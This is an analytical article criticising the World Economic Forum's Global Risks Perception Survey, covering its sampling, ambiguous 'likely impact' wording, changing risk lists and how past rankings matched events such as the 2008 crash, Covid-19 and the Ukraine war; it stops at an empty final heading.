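# Criticisms of the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey

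## How the survey turns opinions into rankings

The World Economic Forum, an organisation near Geneva, has published the Global Risks Report every year since 2006, shortly before its annual meeting of heads of government, company executives and other public figures in Davos. The report is best known for its ranked lists of dangers such as war, extreme weather and recession. The Forum computes these lists from a questionnaire, the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS), which members of its own network fill in. Critics dispute whose opinions the survey collects, what the answers measure and how well past lists fit later events. Much of the dispute is about the wording of a few questions and how the Forum calculates the ranks.

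Other organisations report and reuse the Forum's lists. IISD, a sustainability research institute, reported in 2021 that the Forum's respondents had ranked climate action failure first for impact and second for likelihood. It also covered the 2024 edition. For its *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021*, Sustainability in the Digital Age asked scientists of all disciplines about the Forum's 35 risks, using the Forum's wording. The lists probably spread more easily because they are short and numbered, come from several hundred or more senior people, and appear just as journalists are turning their attention to Davos.

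The World Economic Forum published the latest and 21st edition, the *Global Risks Report 2026*, on 14 January 2026. The Forum produced it alone, after years of partnership with the insurance broker Marsh and with Zurich Insurance Group. Saadia Zahidi, managing director at the Forum, writes in the preface that the report "does not offer predictions". She describes it as a range of potential futures, including worst cases, meant to help leaders prevent and manage crises. But the Forum did ask survey respondents to "predict the evolution" of the conditions behind global risks, according to its summary of the method, and half of them expected a turbulent or stormy world over the next two years.

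### The 2025–2026 questionnaire

The World Economic Forum invited its network to answer the survey between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302. To count, a response needed at least one answer beyond the demographic questions and at least two minutes of answering time. The Forum also used browser cookies to remove repeat submissions, and it dropped partial responses whose IP address and demographic details matched those of a complete one. All 1,302 people answered the opening question about the coming year, but only 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk.

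All respondents worked from the same list of 33 risks. The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. The entries differ a good deal in kind. The list includes "Inflation" and "Infectious diseases", but also "Societal polarization" and "Inequality", which are more like conditions that already exist to some degree than events.

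The first headline ranking covers the coming year. Each respondent had to pick the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026", without giving a probability, and the Forum counted the picks. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar levers against rivals, came first with 18%, or roughly 230 people. State-based armed conflict followed with 14%. Sixteen of the 33 risks drew 1% or less, which is about a dozen people each at most, so a handful of different answers could reorder the bottom half of the list.

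For the two-year and ten-year outlooks, respondents had to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of each risk over each period on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). They were to consider the effect on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. The Forum then averaged the scores given to each risk to get its severity score for each period, and ranked the 33 risks by that score.

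A simple average does not show how much respondents disagree. If 60% of respondents give a risk a 6 and the other 40% give it a 1, the score is 4.0, the same as if everyone had given it a 4. The Forum also does not weight responses to adjust for the make-up of the sample, so the 495 people from business together count for four times as much as the 124 from government. The 1,105 raters include anyone who scored at least one risk for at least one period, so the averages for two risks may come from slightly different groups.

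In its overview of the method, the World Economic Forum describes severity ratings over one, two and ten years, but according to its technical appendix, the one-year list ranks risks by how many respondents chose them first. A risk that everyone considered the second most pressing would get no first-choice picks but would still have a high average severity rating. Pollution came close to this pattern in the 2026 edition, ranking 24th in the one-year count, with about 1% of the picks, but ninth in the two-year outlook.

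A risk's rank also depends heavily on the period respondents are asked about. Geoeconomic confrontation ranks first in the two-year outlook and 19th in the ten-year one, while adverse outcomes of AI rise from 30th to fifth. A risk's rank can also fall without its score falling, because the scores of other risks rose. Most environmental risks fell in the 2026 two-year ranking, but their scores had all fallen as well, so the Forum concluded that concern about the environment had declined in absolute terms.

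Another question produces the interconnection map, a network diagram in the report. The Forum showed each respondent ten risks drawn at random from the list and asked them to name up to five others that each risk would be likely to trigger. Risks appear larger on the map the more often respondents linked them to others, in either direction, and the Forum leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents named. The map therefore shows what respondents believe about cause and effect. Inequality had the most connections in 2026, for the second year running.

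The global rankings come from the GRPS alone, but the report also includes results from a second survey, the Executive Opinion Survey (EOS), which readers can easily confuse with it. The Forum ran the EOS between March and June 2025 among more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies. They chose, from a slightly different list of 34 risks, the five most likely to pose "the biggest threat to your country in the next two years". The Forum counts the choices by country and publishes a top five for each. Executives in Brazil, Canada and Austria all put economic downturn first, though it ranks 11th in the GRPS's two-year outlook. These results are compatible because the executives judged threats to their own country, while GRPS respondents judged severity for the world.

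### From likelihood and impact to severity

The present rating question dates only from the 2023 edition. Up to 2021, the Forum collected two scores for every risk. For the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021*, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how likely each risk was to occur in the next ten years and how severe its impact would be "if it were to occur". The Forum discarded any answer that gave only one of the two scores for a risk. Charlotte Edmond's article for the Forum, *Global risks report 2020*, describes the same two questions for the previous year's 30 risks.

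The scales had already changed. The survey behind the 2017 edition used a 1–7 scale for likelihood and a 1–5 scale for impact, according to Zurich, the insurer and former partner. In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019*, both scales ran from 1 to 5, and every step of the impact scale had a label, from "minimal" to "catastrophic". In 2021 the Forum labelled only the two ends, so that the wording would influence answers less.

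The survey ranked risks separately by likelihood and by impact, so readers could tell which dangers respondents thought improbable but ruinous and which they thought likely but less damaging. In 2021, weapons of mass destruction ranked third by impact but did not make the top ten by likelihood. The concentration of digital power in few hands ranked sixth by likelihood and was missing from the top ten by impact.

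For the *Global Risks Report 2022*, the World Economic Forum then stopped asking about likelihood and had respondents pick nine of 37 risks and rank them by the damage they could do worldwide within ten years. A first place earned nine points, a second place eight, and so on, and the Forum added up the points. It explained that people could rank risks with more confidence than they could rate them on a 1–5 scale. In a separate question, respondents said when each risk would become a critical threat: within two years, in two to five years, or in five to ten. After one edition with the ranking method, the Forum returned to a rating scale for the *Global Risks Report 2023*, now from 1 to 7, and introduced the "likely impact" wording with its two periods.

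That wording no longer contains the condition "if it were to occur". "Likely impact" can mean the damage a risk would do if it happened, or the expected damage after allowing for the chance that it does not happen. A respondent might think that a nuclear accident has a 2% chance and would be a catastrophe, and that a mild recession is almost certain. That respondent would score the accident higher than the recession on the first reading, but might well score it lower on the second. Both answers go into the same average. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* refers in a definition to "the severity of the risk (likelihood or impact)", which suggests that the Forum takes "severity" to cover both.

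Separate questions are still practical in a survey of this size. The United Nations' Global Risk Report, which is easily mistaken for the Forum's, draws on a survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries. Respondents rated 28 risks, and Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that they judged the likelihood, severity and timing of each one separately.

### A changing list of risks

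The Forum also revises the list of risks. In 2021 it added twelve risks and merged others, combining food crises and water crises into "natural resource crises". For the *Global Risks Report 2024* it added seven, gave AI an entry separate from other frontier technologies, and removed entries that described failures of governance. In the 2025 report it merged terrorism into armed conflict and split inequality from lack of economic opportunity. The Forum has also changed the question about the coming year.

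| Edition | Risks on main list | Main rating question | People who answered it | Question on the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35 | Likelihood 1–5 and impact 1–5, over ten years | 664 | None |
| 2022 | 37 | Rank nine risks by severity, over ten years | 893 | None |
| 2023 | 32 | Severity 1–7, over two and ten years | 1,091 | Rank five of 14 |
| 2024 | 34 | Same as 2023 | 1,312 | Choose up to five of 20 |
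| 2025 | 33 | Same as 2023 | 780 | Choose one of 33 |
| 2026 | 33 | Same as 2023 | 1,105 | Choose one of 33 |

The safest comparison is between 2025 and 2026, because the questions behind all three rankings stayed the same. The severity question has been the same since 2023, but the list of risks has changed, so a risk can rise simply because the Forum removed or merged one above it. Shares in the one-year ranking can't be compared between 2024 and 2025, because respondents could choose five risks in 2024 but only one in 2025, and a person might include a risk among five that they would never choose alone. Rankings from before 2023 are based on different questions.

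Even the 2025 and 2026 risk lists, the safest pair to compare, don't match exactly. The Forum reports one change for 2026, the renaming of "Cyber espionage and warfare" as "Cyber insecurity". But in 2025 it counted cybercrime under "Crime and illicit economic activity", while the 2026 definitions put ransomware, data theft and online fraud under "Cyber insecurity". The crime entry had one of the biggest falls in the 2026 two-year outlook. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much of that fall came from the new definitions and how much from respondents changing their minds.

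Under a chart of top risks from 2009 to 2019, the Forum acknowledged that risks "may not be strictly comparable across years". In recent editions it puts this more favourably, writing that the basic concept of each risk has stayed "broadly consistent".

The World Economic Forum still compares rankings that are years apart. In *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), an article that accompanied the latest edition, it reports that environmental risks have lost priority in the short term. As support, it notes that extreme weather ranked first and climate action failure third on the two-year list in 2022. The 2022 survey's only question with a two-year window asked when a risk would become critical, so that list counts judgements of timing, whereas the 2026 list averages judgements of severity. Climate action failure also could not have ranked in 2026, because the Forum split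 it into two risks for 2023 and deleted both for 2024. The decline between 2025 and 2026 is better supported because the question was the same in both years.

The article's claim that technological risks have become more prominent has a similar weakness. The two-year top ten included one technological risk in 2022, cybersecurity, and two in 2026. The added risk is "Misinformation and disinformation", which was not on the list in 2022 and which the Forum classed as a societal risk until it reclassified it as technological for 2024.

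## Who answers, and what their answers measure

The ranks would depend on who fills in the questionnaire even if the list of risks and the wording were fixed. Of the 1,302 people whose answers the World Economic Forum kept for the 2026 edition, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society and 10% from government. Men made up 59.9%. Europe was home to 37.3% of respondents and Northern America to 19.1%, so more than half lived in regions with about 14% of the world's population. Another 5.6% lived in Sub-Saharan Africa.

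Critics have objected to this mix for years. In *Global Risks Report* (2018), a commentary on that year's edition, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies pointed out that 49% of the respondents who gave their details came from business, 70% were men, 43% were in Europe and 22% in North America. In *#Reviewing The 2021 Global Risks Report*, written for The Strategy Bridge, Natasha Fernando complained that only 2.2% were under 30, a share that is now 11%. The older figures overstate the present imbalance, but business is still the largest group and Europe the largest region.

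All of these people also have some tie to the Forum. IFLScience's *These are the biggest threats facing the world in 2025* says that to take part, you already have to be "in" with the organisation. The Forum has at times recruited slightly more widely. For the 2022 edition, it also recruited through its advisory board's professional networks and among members of the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body.

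### Why there is no margin of error

The GRPS uses a convenience sample, made up of people the Forum could reach who were willing to answer, rather than a random sample from a defined population. A margin of error describes how much a figure would vary if pollsters repeated the same random draw many times, and calculating it requires each member of the population to have a known chance of selection. In a random sample of 1,302, the 18% who picked geoeconomic confrontation as the leading risk for 2026 would carry a margin of about 2 percentage points, but that margin would be meaningless for the Forum's sample.

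Polling organisations give the same warning about online panels that people join by choice. The polling company Gallup says such panels break the assumptions behind ordinary confidence intervals. In *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as calling a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". A larger sample would not help, because doubling the number of people from the same network would shrink the calculated margin without including anyone from outside it.

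Random selection has problems too, since most people now refuse to answer. In Northern and Western Europe, the median response rate for the latest World Risk Poll, a survey of the general public, was 3%, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). But pollsters can weight their responses to match census figures for age, gender and education. The Forum cannot do this because it has no census of "leaders and experts". It also publishes the number of responses but not the number of invitations, so outsiders cannot work out how many people declined.

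The World Economic Forum lists "area of expertise" among the details it used to describe its sample, but the published profile covers only gender, age, region and type of organisation. Readers cannot tell how many respondents know much about epidemics or debt. Fernando suspected that environmental activists would place geopolitical risks lower because those risks fall outside their field. If so, the share of environmental specialists, which the Forum has not published, affects the rank of every environmental risk.

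### What reweighting could change

A hypothetical example shows how much the regional mix could matter. Suppose the 56.4% of respondents from Europe and Northern America rate a risk 5.0 on average, and everyone else rates it 4.2. The Forum's simple average would be 0.564 × 5.0 + 0.436 × 4.2 = 4.65. Weighting the two groups by population would lower the average to 0.14 × 5.0 + 0.86 × 4.2 = 4.31.

A drop of 0.34 could move this risk down several places if the other scores stayed the same. The Forum plots its 33 two-year severity scores on a chart that runs from 2.5 to 5.5, so neighbouring risks are less than 0.1 apart on average.

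Weighting responses by population may not be the right correction. Southern Asia has about a quarter of the world's people but supplied 6.9% of the respondents, so about 90 members of the Forum's network would represent two billion people. Giving every respondent equal weight is also a choice, and it favours the places and professions where the Forum has the most contacts.

The Forum's best evidence that the mix of respondents matters little is a comparison of groups within the sample. It reports "general alignment" between academics, executives, officials and others about the most severe risks of the next two years. All of them rate geoeconomic confrontation and misinformation as key risks. Lower down the list, government and business respondents worry more than others about economic downturn. Younger respondents rank misinformation above geoeconomic confrontation. This suggests that a different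 balance of professions would leave the top of the two-year list much as it is. The comparison can't show whether people outside the network would agree, because none of them took part.

Another defence is that an elite sample suits some purposes. The United Nations, which runs a similar survey, argues that perceptions matter because they "directly influence what actions can be taken". Asking influential people is the way to learn what they are likely to act on. This is a good argument for the survey, but it narrows what the ranks mean. If environmental risks fall in the ranking, that shows a change of priorities in the Forum's network, and is little evidence about opinion in general or the environment. Nathan Oxley of the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, raised the remaining problem when the 2020 edition appeared. His *Risky business* (2020) asked whose knowledge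 counts in these discussions, given that boardrooms and cabinets use them to make real decisions.

### What other groups answer

The United Nations surveyed a different group between February and May 2024 for the first edition of its Global Risk Report. Of the 1,111 respondents it kept, 9.5% came from the private sector, about a quarter of that sector's share in the Forum's latest sample. Europe and Northern America accounted for 46.3% of respondents, and Sub-Saharan Africa for 19.7%. Like the Forum's, this was a convenience sample, built around risk specialists, governments and organisations with formal links to the UN.

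The results overlap more than the elite-sample criticism would suggest. In the UN survey, climate change inaction came first, large-scale pollution second, and misinformation and disinformation third. Environmental risks led in every region. The UN respondents were looking ahead to 2050, so the fairer comparison is with the Forum's 2026 ten-year outlook, where environmental risks take the first three places and misinformation the fourth. The Forum's network does not seem to be an outlier, at least on long-term environmental danger.

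Region mattered more for other risks. Respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa ranked a new pandemic higher than those in any other region did. A global financial crisis made the top ten only there and in Latin America and the Caribbean. A new pandemic came 12th of 28 in the UN list, while infectious diseases came 19th of 34 in the ten-year outlook the Forum published the same year. The larger share of African respondents in the UN survey probably explains part of that gap, though the periods and wording also differ.

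The general public gives quite different answers, mostly because the question is different. Gallup conducted 143,459 interviews in 140 countries and territories in 2025 for the World Risk Poll, which it carries out for the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. It selected people at random everywhere but China, where it used an opt-in web panel, and weighted the global results by population. *The Quiet Hazards* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026) lists traffic accidents as the most common worry, followed by prolonged severe weather such as drought, which worries 71% of adults. Traffic accidents are not on the Forum's list. Gallup's interviewers asked what could seriously harm the respondents themselves, whereas the Forum asks what could harm the world, so the same person could sensibly give different answers to the two surveys.

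The public's answers have also been steadier. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report* (2024) shows that people most often named road accidents as the greatest risk to their safety in daily life in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Only 7% named Covid-19 in 2021, the pandemic's second year, according to ASIS International's *Experienced Risks*. People can judge daily dangers from their own experience, but they can rarely judge future global crises that way, so the Forum's respondents probably rely more on what they read.

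Nancy Hey compares the three surveys for the Foundation in *What three major risk reports tell us about the world's risk landscape* and counts their different perspectives as a strength. That seems right within limits, but even in a representative sample, worry would not be a measure of danger. India and China are among six countries where people report the most harm from everyday hazards but worry relatively little about them.

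### Two readings of "likely impact"

The severity question is also ambiguous, which no change of sample could fix. Respondents can read "likely impact" as harm alone or as harm weighted by its probability, and which reading they choose can reverse the order in which they rank two risks.

Suppose one risk has a 1% chance of happening and would do harm of 7 on the Forum's scale, while another has a 90% chance and would do harm of 3. A respondent who thinks only about harm scores them 7 and 3, so the first risk ranks higher. A respondent who multiplies harm by probability gets 0.07 and 2.7, so the second ranks higher. Since the scale starts at 1 and allows only whole numbers, this respondent would probably enter 1 and 3.

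If a share *s* of respondents reads the question the first way and the rest read it the second way, the catastrophe's average is 7*s* + 1 × (1 − *s*), or 1 + 6*s*, while the everyday problem's average stays at 3. The catastrophe therefore ranks higher when more than a third of respondents take the first reading. Everyone in this example agrees about the chances and the harm, so the rank depends only on how they understood two words.

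In describing its method, the Forum mentions no test of how respondents understood the phrase. Before the latest World Risk Poll, Gallup interviewed 90 people in eight countries to check whether they understood proposed new questions as intended. The United Nations avoided the ambiguity by asking about likelihood and severity separately, then combined the two scores into a single measure of importance.

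Even professionals misread the Forum's ranks. In *WEF Annual risk report, 2025*, Rikard Lundgren, who heads a risk advisory firm, says respondents rank the risks' "probabilities", which the severity question does not ask for. His main complaint is that a preselected list misses new dangers, and he says the Forum overlooked mass migration and public debt. Both were on the 2025 list, as "Involuntary migration or displacement" and "Debt". His general complaint is stronger than those examples, because respondents may nominate a missing risk, but it cannot enter the ranking when nobody else has scored it.

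### Do the ranks follow the news?

When people have no figures to hand, they often judge an event more probable if they can easily recall an example, a tendency psychologists call availability bias. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies saw it in the 2018 rankings, which it said "tend to reflect recent or novel events". Cyberattacks had entered the top five risks by likelihood after the WannaCry attack spread to computers worldwide. Large-scale involuntary migration, among the most probable risks in 2016 and 2017, had dropped out of the top five. The Forum describes geoeconomic confrontation, the leading risk for 2026, as "top of mind for respondents".

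A change in a risk's rank after an event is weak evidence of bias by itself, because the event may have changed the danger. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in the two-year outlook after a year of disputes over tariffs. Headlines may have swayed respondents, or respondents may have learned that governments were more willing to use tariffs than expected. Telling these apart requires a measure of the danger that does not depend on anyone's perception.

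In *Misperceptions of Risk* (2024), Scott, Iannuzzi Zubler and Rogach compared the survey's ranking of infectious diseases with a European Commission index of epidemic risk by country. The ranking fell from sixth in 2022 to 23rd in 2024, while the index stayed roughly flat. They argued that Covid-19 had changed perceptions much more than it had changed the underlying probability or severity. All three worked for Zurich, then one of the report's partners. The Forum published Iannuzzi Zubler's version of the same analysis on its own website as *How misperceptions of risk could undermine global risk resilience*.

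The sixth and 23rd places are not directly comparable, because the first came from the 2022 ten-year ranking and the second from the 2024 two-year outlook, and the question had also changed. In the ten-year rankings, infectious diseases fell 13 places, from sixth in 2022 to 19th in 2024. In 2022 they also ranked fifth among the risks that respondents expected to become critical within two years, as a table in Wall Street Examiner's *Visualized* (2022) shows, so their fall to 23rd in the 2024 two-year outlook was 18 places. The new questions may account for some of these declines. Infectious diseases slipped further once the question stopped changing, to 27th in the two-year outlook in both 2025 and 2026, and to 22nd in the 2026 ten-year outlook.

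Some of the short-term fall was reasonable. Respondents to the 2022 edition answered in September and October 2021, when Covid-19 was still killing thousands of people a day. Two years later the emergency had passed, and war and inflation had become more pressing. The ten-year fall is harder to justify, because the chance of a new pandemic in a given decade should depend little on whether the last one has just ended. The Commission's index, however, measures how exposed and vulnerable countries are and how well they could cope, not the chance of a pandemic. This comparison is still the best published evidence that the ranks follow attention, because they have rarely been checked against a separate measure.

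Scott and colleagues did not conclude that perceptions always overstate risks. They thought concern about climate change had risen to match the data. They also thought weapons of mass destruction had "almost fallen off the radar", although nuclear arsenals and international tensions did not justify the drop in concern.

Heavy news coverage evidently does not raise a risk's ranking at once. In the autumn of 2022, when the war in Ukraine dominated the news, respondents did not rank armed conflict as a leading two-year risk. Interstate conflict entered the two-year top ten only in the 2024 edition, and the survey for that edition closed before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In the 2025 edition, armed conflict was the leading risk for the coming year, with 23% of the picks, and the World Economic Forum acknowledged that it "was overlooked as a leading two-year risk two years ago".

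Researchers at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian centre that studies global crises, questioned whether respondents' answers were consistent. In Lawrence and Homer-Dixon's *Are we doing any better?* (2024), Michael Lawrence observes that the ranks vary with "the most pressing concerns of the moment", and suggests that misinformation rose in the ranking because billions of people were about to vote. Thomas Homer-Dixon notes that interstate conflict ranked fifth in the two-year outlook but was missing from the ten-year top ten. Yet nearly two-thirds of respondents expected upheaval or catastrophe within a decade, and he argues that such a world would surely see more war.

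The 2026 answers follow the same pattern. Armed conflict ranks fifth over two years and 12th over ten, while 57% of respondents expect a turbulent or stormy decade. These answers can be consistent. If respondents expect nearly every risk to get worse, conflict can score higher over ten years than over two and still drop in the ranking because other risks' scores rise more. Lawrence also praised parts of the 2024 edition, including its closer attention to how one risk can set off another.

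Robert Muir-Wood, who builds models of natural catastrophes, suspected that respondents had begun to answer a different question. In *How Did the Global Risk Report Become Existential?* (2020), he argued that people in the early editions named what they thought would do most damage in the next year. By 2020, he argued, they were naming long-term problems that belonged on the next year's agenda, although nobody had restated the question. As evidence, he pointed to environmental risks, which were absent from the top five between 2007 and 2010 but took all five places by likelihood in 2020. One was "climate action failure", which is a failure of policy more than an event.

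The official question always covered more than the next year. Erwann Michel-Kerjan, a member of the report's advisory board, wrote in Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk* (2017) that the report took a ten-year view. The rise of environmental risks could also reflect better climate science or growing damage. But Muir-Wood's suspicion was plausible when a single ten-year question covered both urgent and distant dangers. The separate two-year and ten-year outlooks introduced in 2023 have eased the problem. In 2026, respondents put five environmental risks in the top ten for the ten-year period and only two in the top ten for the two-year period, so they seem to distinguish between the periods.

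Most of the survey's defenders claim less for it than its critics assume. Danny Ralph of the Cambridge centre values the clarity of the ranking because it helps organisations recognise threats to whole systems, but calls it "just the first step", after which companies have to work through scenarios to estimate what a given shock would cost them. Oxley doubts how the questions frame the future, but says the judgements are human rather than useless. Michel-Kerjan warned scientists not to expect precise measurement of so many risks. He saw the value in covering a broad range of them, mapping their connections and repeating the exercise every year.

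Repeating the survey can show a trend in opinion only if mostly the same people answer nearly the same question each time. The number of people who rated the severity of risks has varied considerably between editions, and the Forum does not say how many of them had answered before.

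## How past rankings compare with later events

The Forum has rarely published anything that later events could prove right or wrong. This complicates two common judgments of the survey, that it warned of the 2008 crash and that it missed Covid-19.

### What a fair test needs

A testable forecast has a clearly defined event, a deadline and a probability, such as a 20% probability that a new virus will kill more than a million people before January 2030. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast would score 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it didn't.

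A forecast's accuracy score means little unless it is compared with the score of another forecast, usually a simple one based on how often the event happened in the past. The twentieth century had three major influenza pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, or 0.3 per decade. If pandemics arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − e^(−0.3), about 26%. Expert forecasts add information only if, over many questions, they are more accurate than simple estimates like this one.

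The Forum's severity scores lack the details needed to check them as forecasts. A score of 5 out of 7 for "Infectious diseases" over ten years doesn't specify a disease or a death toll, and no defined event has to happen before the ten years end. Nobody can convert the score into a probability, and the Forum publishes no comparison forecast. The count of respondents who chose each risk for the coming year has the same gaps, since 18% of respondents choosing a risk doesn't mean that a crisis has an 18% chance of happening.

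The oldest editions came closer. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2007* placed 23 risks in five bands of likelihood over ten years, from below 1% to above 20%, and five bands of economic loss, from $2–10 billion to more than $1 trillion. The bands were crude, and the top likelihood band ran from a one-in-five chance to near certainty. Analysts used insurance-style statistics where they had enough data and expert opinion for most of the rest.

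These early positions predate the survey in its current form. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* (2009), just over 120 people answered the GRPS, and the Forum used their answers only to draw the links between risks. It took likelihood and severity from a separate assessment. The success most often credited to the rankings, on the financial crisis, therefore came from a different method.

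A warning can also make a sound forecast look wrong by prompting people to prevent the crisis. Suppose a crisis has a 40% chance if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they prepare. If they heed the warning and no crisis comes, anyone scoring the 40% forecast will count it against the forecaster. Forecasters can avoid this by giving both probabilities in advance, so that only the one whose condition is met is scored. The Forum has never asked its respondents for such pairs. Prevention can excuse a high ranking only where someone can show that a government or company acted on the warning, and it can't excuse ranking a danger too low.

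### The financial crisis and the Chinese slowdown

*Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices* (Costola, Donadelli and colleagues, 2022) lists the Forum's top five risks for every edition from 2007 to 2019. Asset price collapse ranked first by impact in each of the first four editions.

The 2007 edition deserves credit for noting that house prices had doubled in real terms within ten years in most mature markets and that many experts feared a major correction. The entry on this risk also covered excessive debt, which turned out to be central to the financial crisis. But asset price collapse ranked only fifth by likelihood, behind a breakdown of information infrastructure, chronic disease in rich countries, an oil price shock and a hard landing in China.

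Of the risk's four top rankings, only the first was clearly an early warning. The American mortgage crisis had already begun by January 2008, when the risk came first on both lists. The Forum completed the 2009 assessment in October 2008, the month after Lehman Brothers failed, and kept the risk at the top because it expected further losses. The risk came first again in 2010, but no collapse on the scale of 2008 followed in the next ten years.

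The 2007 list was less accurate about another financial risk, a fall in the US dollar. The dollar rose rapidly against most other currencies when the crisis peaked in late 2008, although many experts had expected it to keep losing value.

An economic slowdown in China ranked among the top five risks by likelihood in 2007, 2009 and 2010, and by impact in 2008. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2010* (2010) set the threshold at growth below 6%, so this is one of the few entries that anyone can check against a published figure. In the Forum's *How have global risks evolved?* (2015), Catherine Bolgar, a contributing writer for Zurich, concedes that the slowdown had not been as severe as feared. Growth had eased to 7.7%.

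The 2010 edition covered the ten years to January 2020. Weeks later, the pandemic shut down much of the Chinese economy, and growth for the year fell far below 6%. Extending the period by one year would therefore change the result from a miss to a hit, although the cause had little to do with the original concern.

The Chinese government may also have averted the slowdown with the very large stimulus programme it launched in late 2008, though it would have known without the Forum's report that exports were collapsing. One miss also isn't enough to show that the estimated likelihood was wrong. If the experts thought the chance of such a slowdown was 25%, they expected it not to happen three times out of four.

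### Pandemics and war

Pandemics ranked fourth by impact in 2007 and fifth in 2008, but were not in the top five by likelihood in either year. In 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, "rapid and massive spread of infectious diseases" ranked second by impact. These rankings contradict one criticism made since Covid-19, that infectious disease had never reached a top five before 2020.

Infectious disease was out of the top five again by 2016. In the edition of 15 January 2020, it ranked tenth by impact and was outside the top ten by likelihood. China locked down Wuhan eight days later, and Power Magazine thought the tenth place notable given the outbreak. A year later, infectious disease ranked first by impact. Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021) says it had last held that place in 2006, but according to Bolgar, the Forum did not rank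 risks that year.

The survey still asked about likelihood and impact separately, as IISD's *Environmental Hazards Feature in 2020 Global Risk Report* (2020) notes, so the two lists should be judged separately. A pandemic with a roughly one-in-four chance per decade belongs below extreme weather, which happens every year, on any list ranked by likelihood. Its absence from the top ten by likelihood was therefore not necessarily an error, even in January 2020.

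The impact list is harder to defend. Respondents scored impact on the assumption that the event would happen, so the arrival of a pandemic should not by itself have raised the score. They either underestimated the damage before 2020 or overreacted afterwards.

Emilio Granados Franco, lead author of the 2020 edition, responded for the Forum that May in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (Knutson, 2020). He pointed out that the 2016 report had warned of further pandemics after Ebola and of increasingly complicated outbreaks. The 2020 report also cautioned that vaccine hesitancy and drug resistance were undermining progress against pandemics. This is a fair defence of the text, which the Forum's staff and partners write, but not of the rankings, because respondents had moved infectious disease down the list in the meantime.

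Børge Brende, the Forum's president, came closer to conceding the point in March 2020, when he wrote that people tend to find risks most threatening when they are "readily perceptible" through personal exposure or media coverage. Knutson recounts that climate issues began to dominate the survey after 2016, as concern about Ebola declined.

Interstate conflict fell in the rankings in the years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea, it ranked first by likelihood and fourth by impact. It was fourth by likelihood in 2016, outside the top five on both measures from 2017 to 2019, and outside the top ten on both in 2020. The last edition before the invasion appeared on 11 January 2022, six weeks earlier. The World Economic Forum had closed the survey on 12 October 2021, before the United States began warning publicly of an attack. In that edition's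 ten-year ranking, geoeconomic confrontation was tenth and interstate conflict was not in the top ten.

Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine both fell within the ten-year periods covered by the 2015 and 2020 editions. The 2015 edition ranked these two risks higher, so in January 2020 it was a better guide to them than the new edition. Other dangers may have grown and pushed these two down. But both risks ranked high just after a related event and then slipped as it receded, which is what one would expect if respondents were following the news.

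### Scoring the 2007 list

The 2007 list of the top five risks by impact is a good test case because the ten-year period it covered ended in January 2017. The result depends on whether any event that fits a risk's name counts, or only one that meets a narrower description. The Society of Actuaries' *Glossary of Risks* (2011) provides such descriptions of the 2007 risks, which the Society updated for its own survey. For example, it describes an oil shock as a steep rise in prices "due to major supply disruption", and a pandemic as one "with high mortality".

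| 2007 risk, in order of impact | Broad, by January 2009 | Broad, by January 2017 | Narrow, by January 2017 | Narrow, by January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset price collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrenchment from globalisation | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Interstate and civil wars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemics | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oil price shock | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
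| **Clear hits** | **3** | **5** | **2** | **5** |

The asset price risk matches later events under every interpretation. Oil rose from $60 a barrel in early 2007 to $145 in July 2008, but growing demand, notably from China, was a major cause, so the spike is a poor match for the oil risk if that is defined narrowly as a supply disruption. Prices rose again in 2011, though by much less, when civil war cut Libya's exports. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a better match because it disrupted Russian supplies.

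Whether the pandemic entry counts as correct depends on both the deadline and the definition of a pandemic. The H1N1 swine flu of 2009 was officially a pandemic, but it killed far fewer people than governments had feared. Covid-19 fits any definition but came three years after the deadline. The Forum itself did not treat H1N1 as the event it had warned about. In its 2010 edition, it defined the pandemic risk as a lack of preparedness that leads to greater loss of life and the breakdown of essential systems, and listed the emergence of H1N1 among the things that made this risk worse.

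It is unclear when retrenchment from globalization moved from politics into policy. In January 2009 the Forum still described protectionism in rich countries as a possibility. By January 2017 Britain had voted to leave the European Union and the United States had elected Donald Trump, but the broad American tariffs began only in 2018.

The war entry was the easiest to get right. Russia and Georgia fought in August 2008 and Syria's civil war began in 2011, so the entry counts as correct throughout. But the World Economic Forum noted in the 2007 edition that civil war had taken hold in Iraq the year before, and a forecaster who knew only that wars are common would also have predicted one. A perfect score of five on the broad reading is therefore much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems.

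The 2007 list by likelihood is closer to a forecast, and it matched later events less well. Two of its five risks clearly occurred, a collapse in asset prices and a spike in oil prices. China had no hard landing by 2017, and there was no worldwide breakdown of information infrastructure. The remaining risk, chronic disease in rich countries, was already widespread in 2007, so it is unclear what would have counted as it occurring.

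### Studies of the whole record

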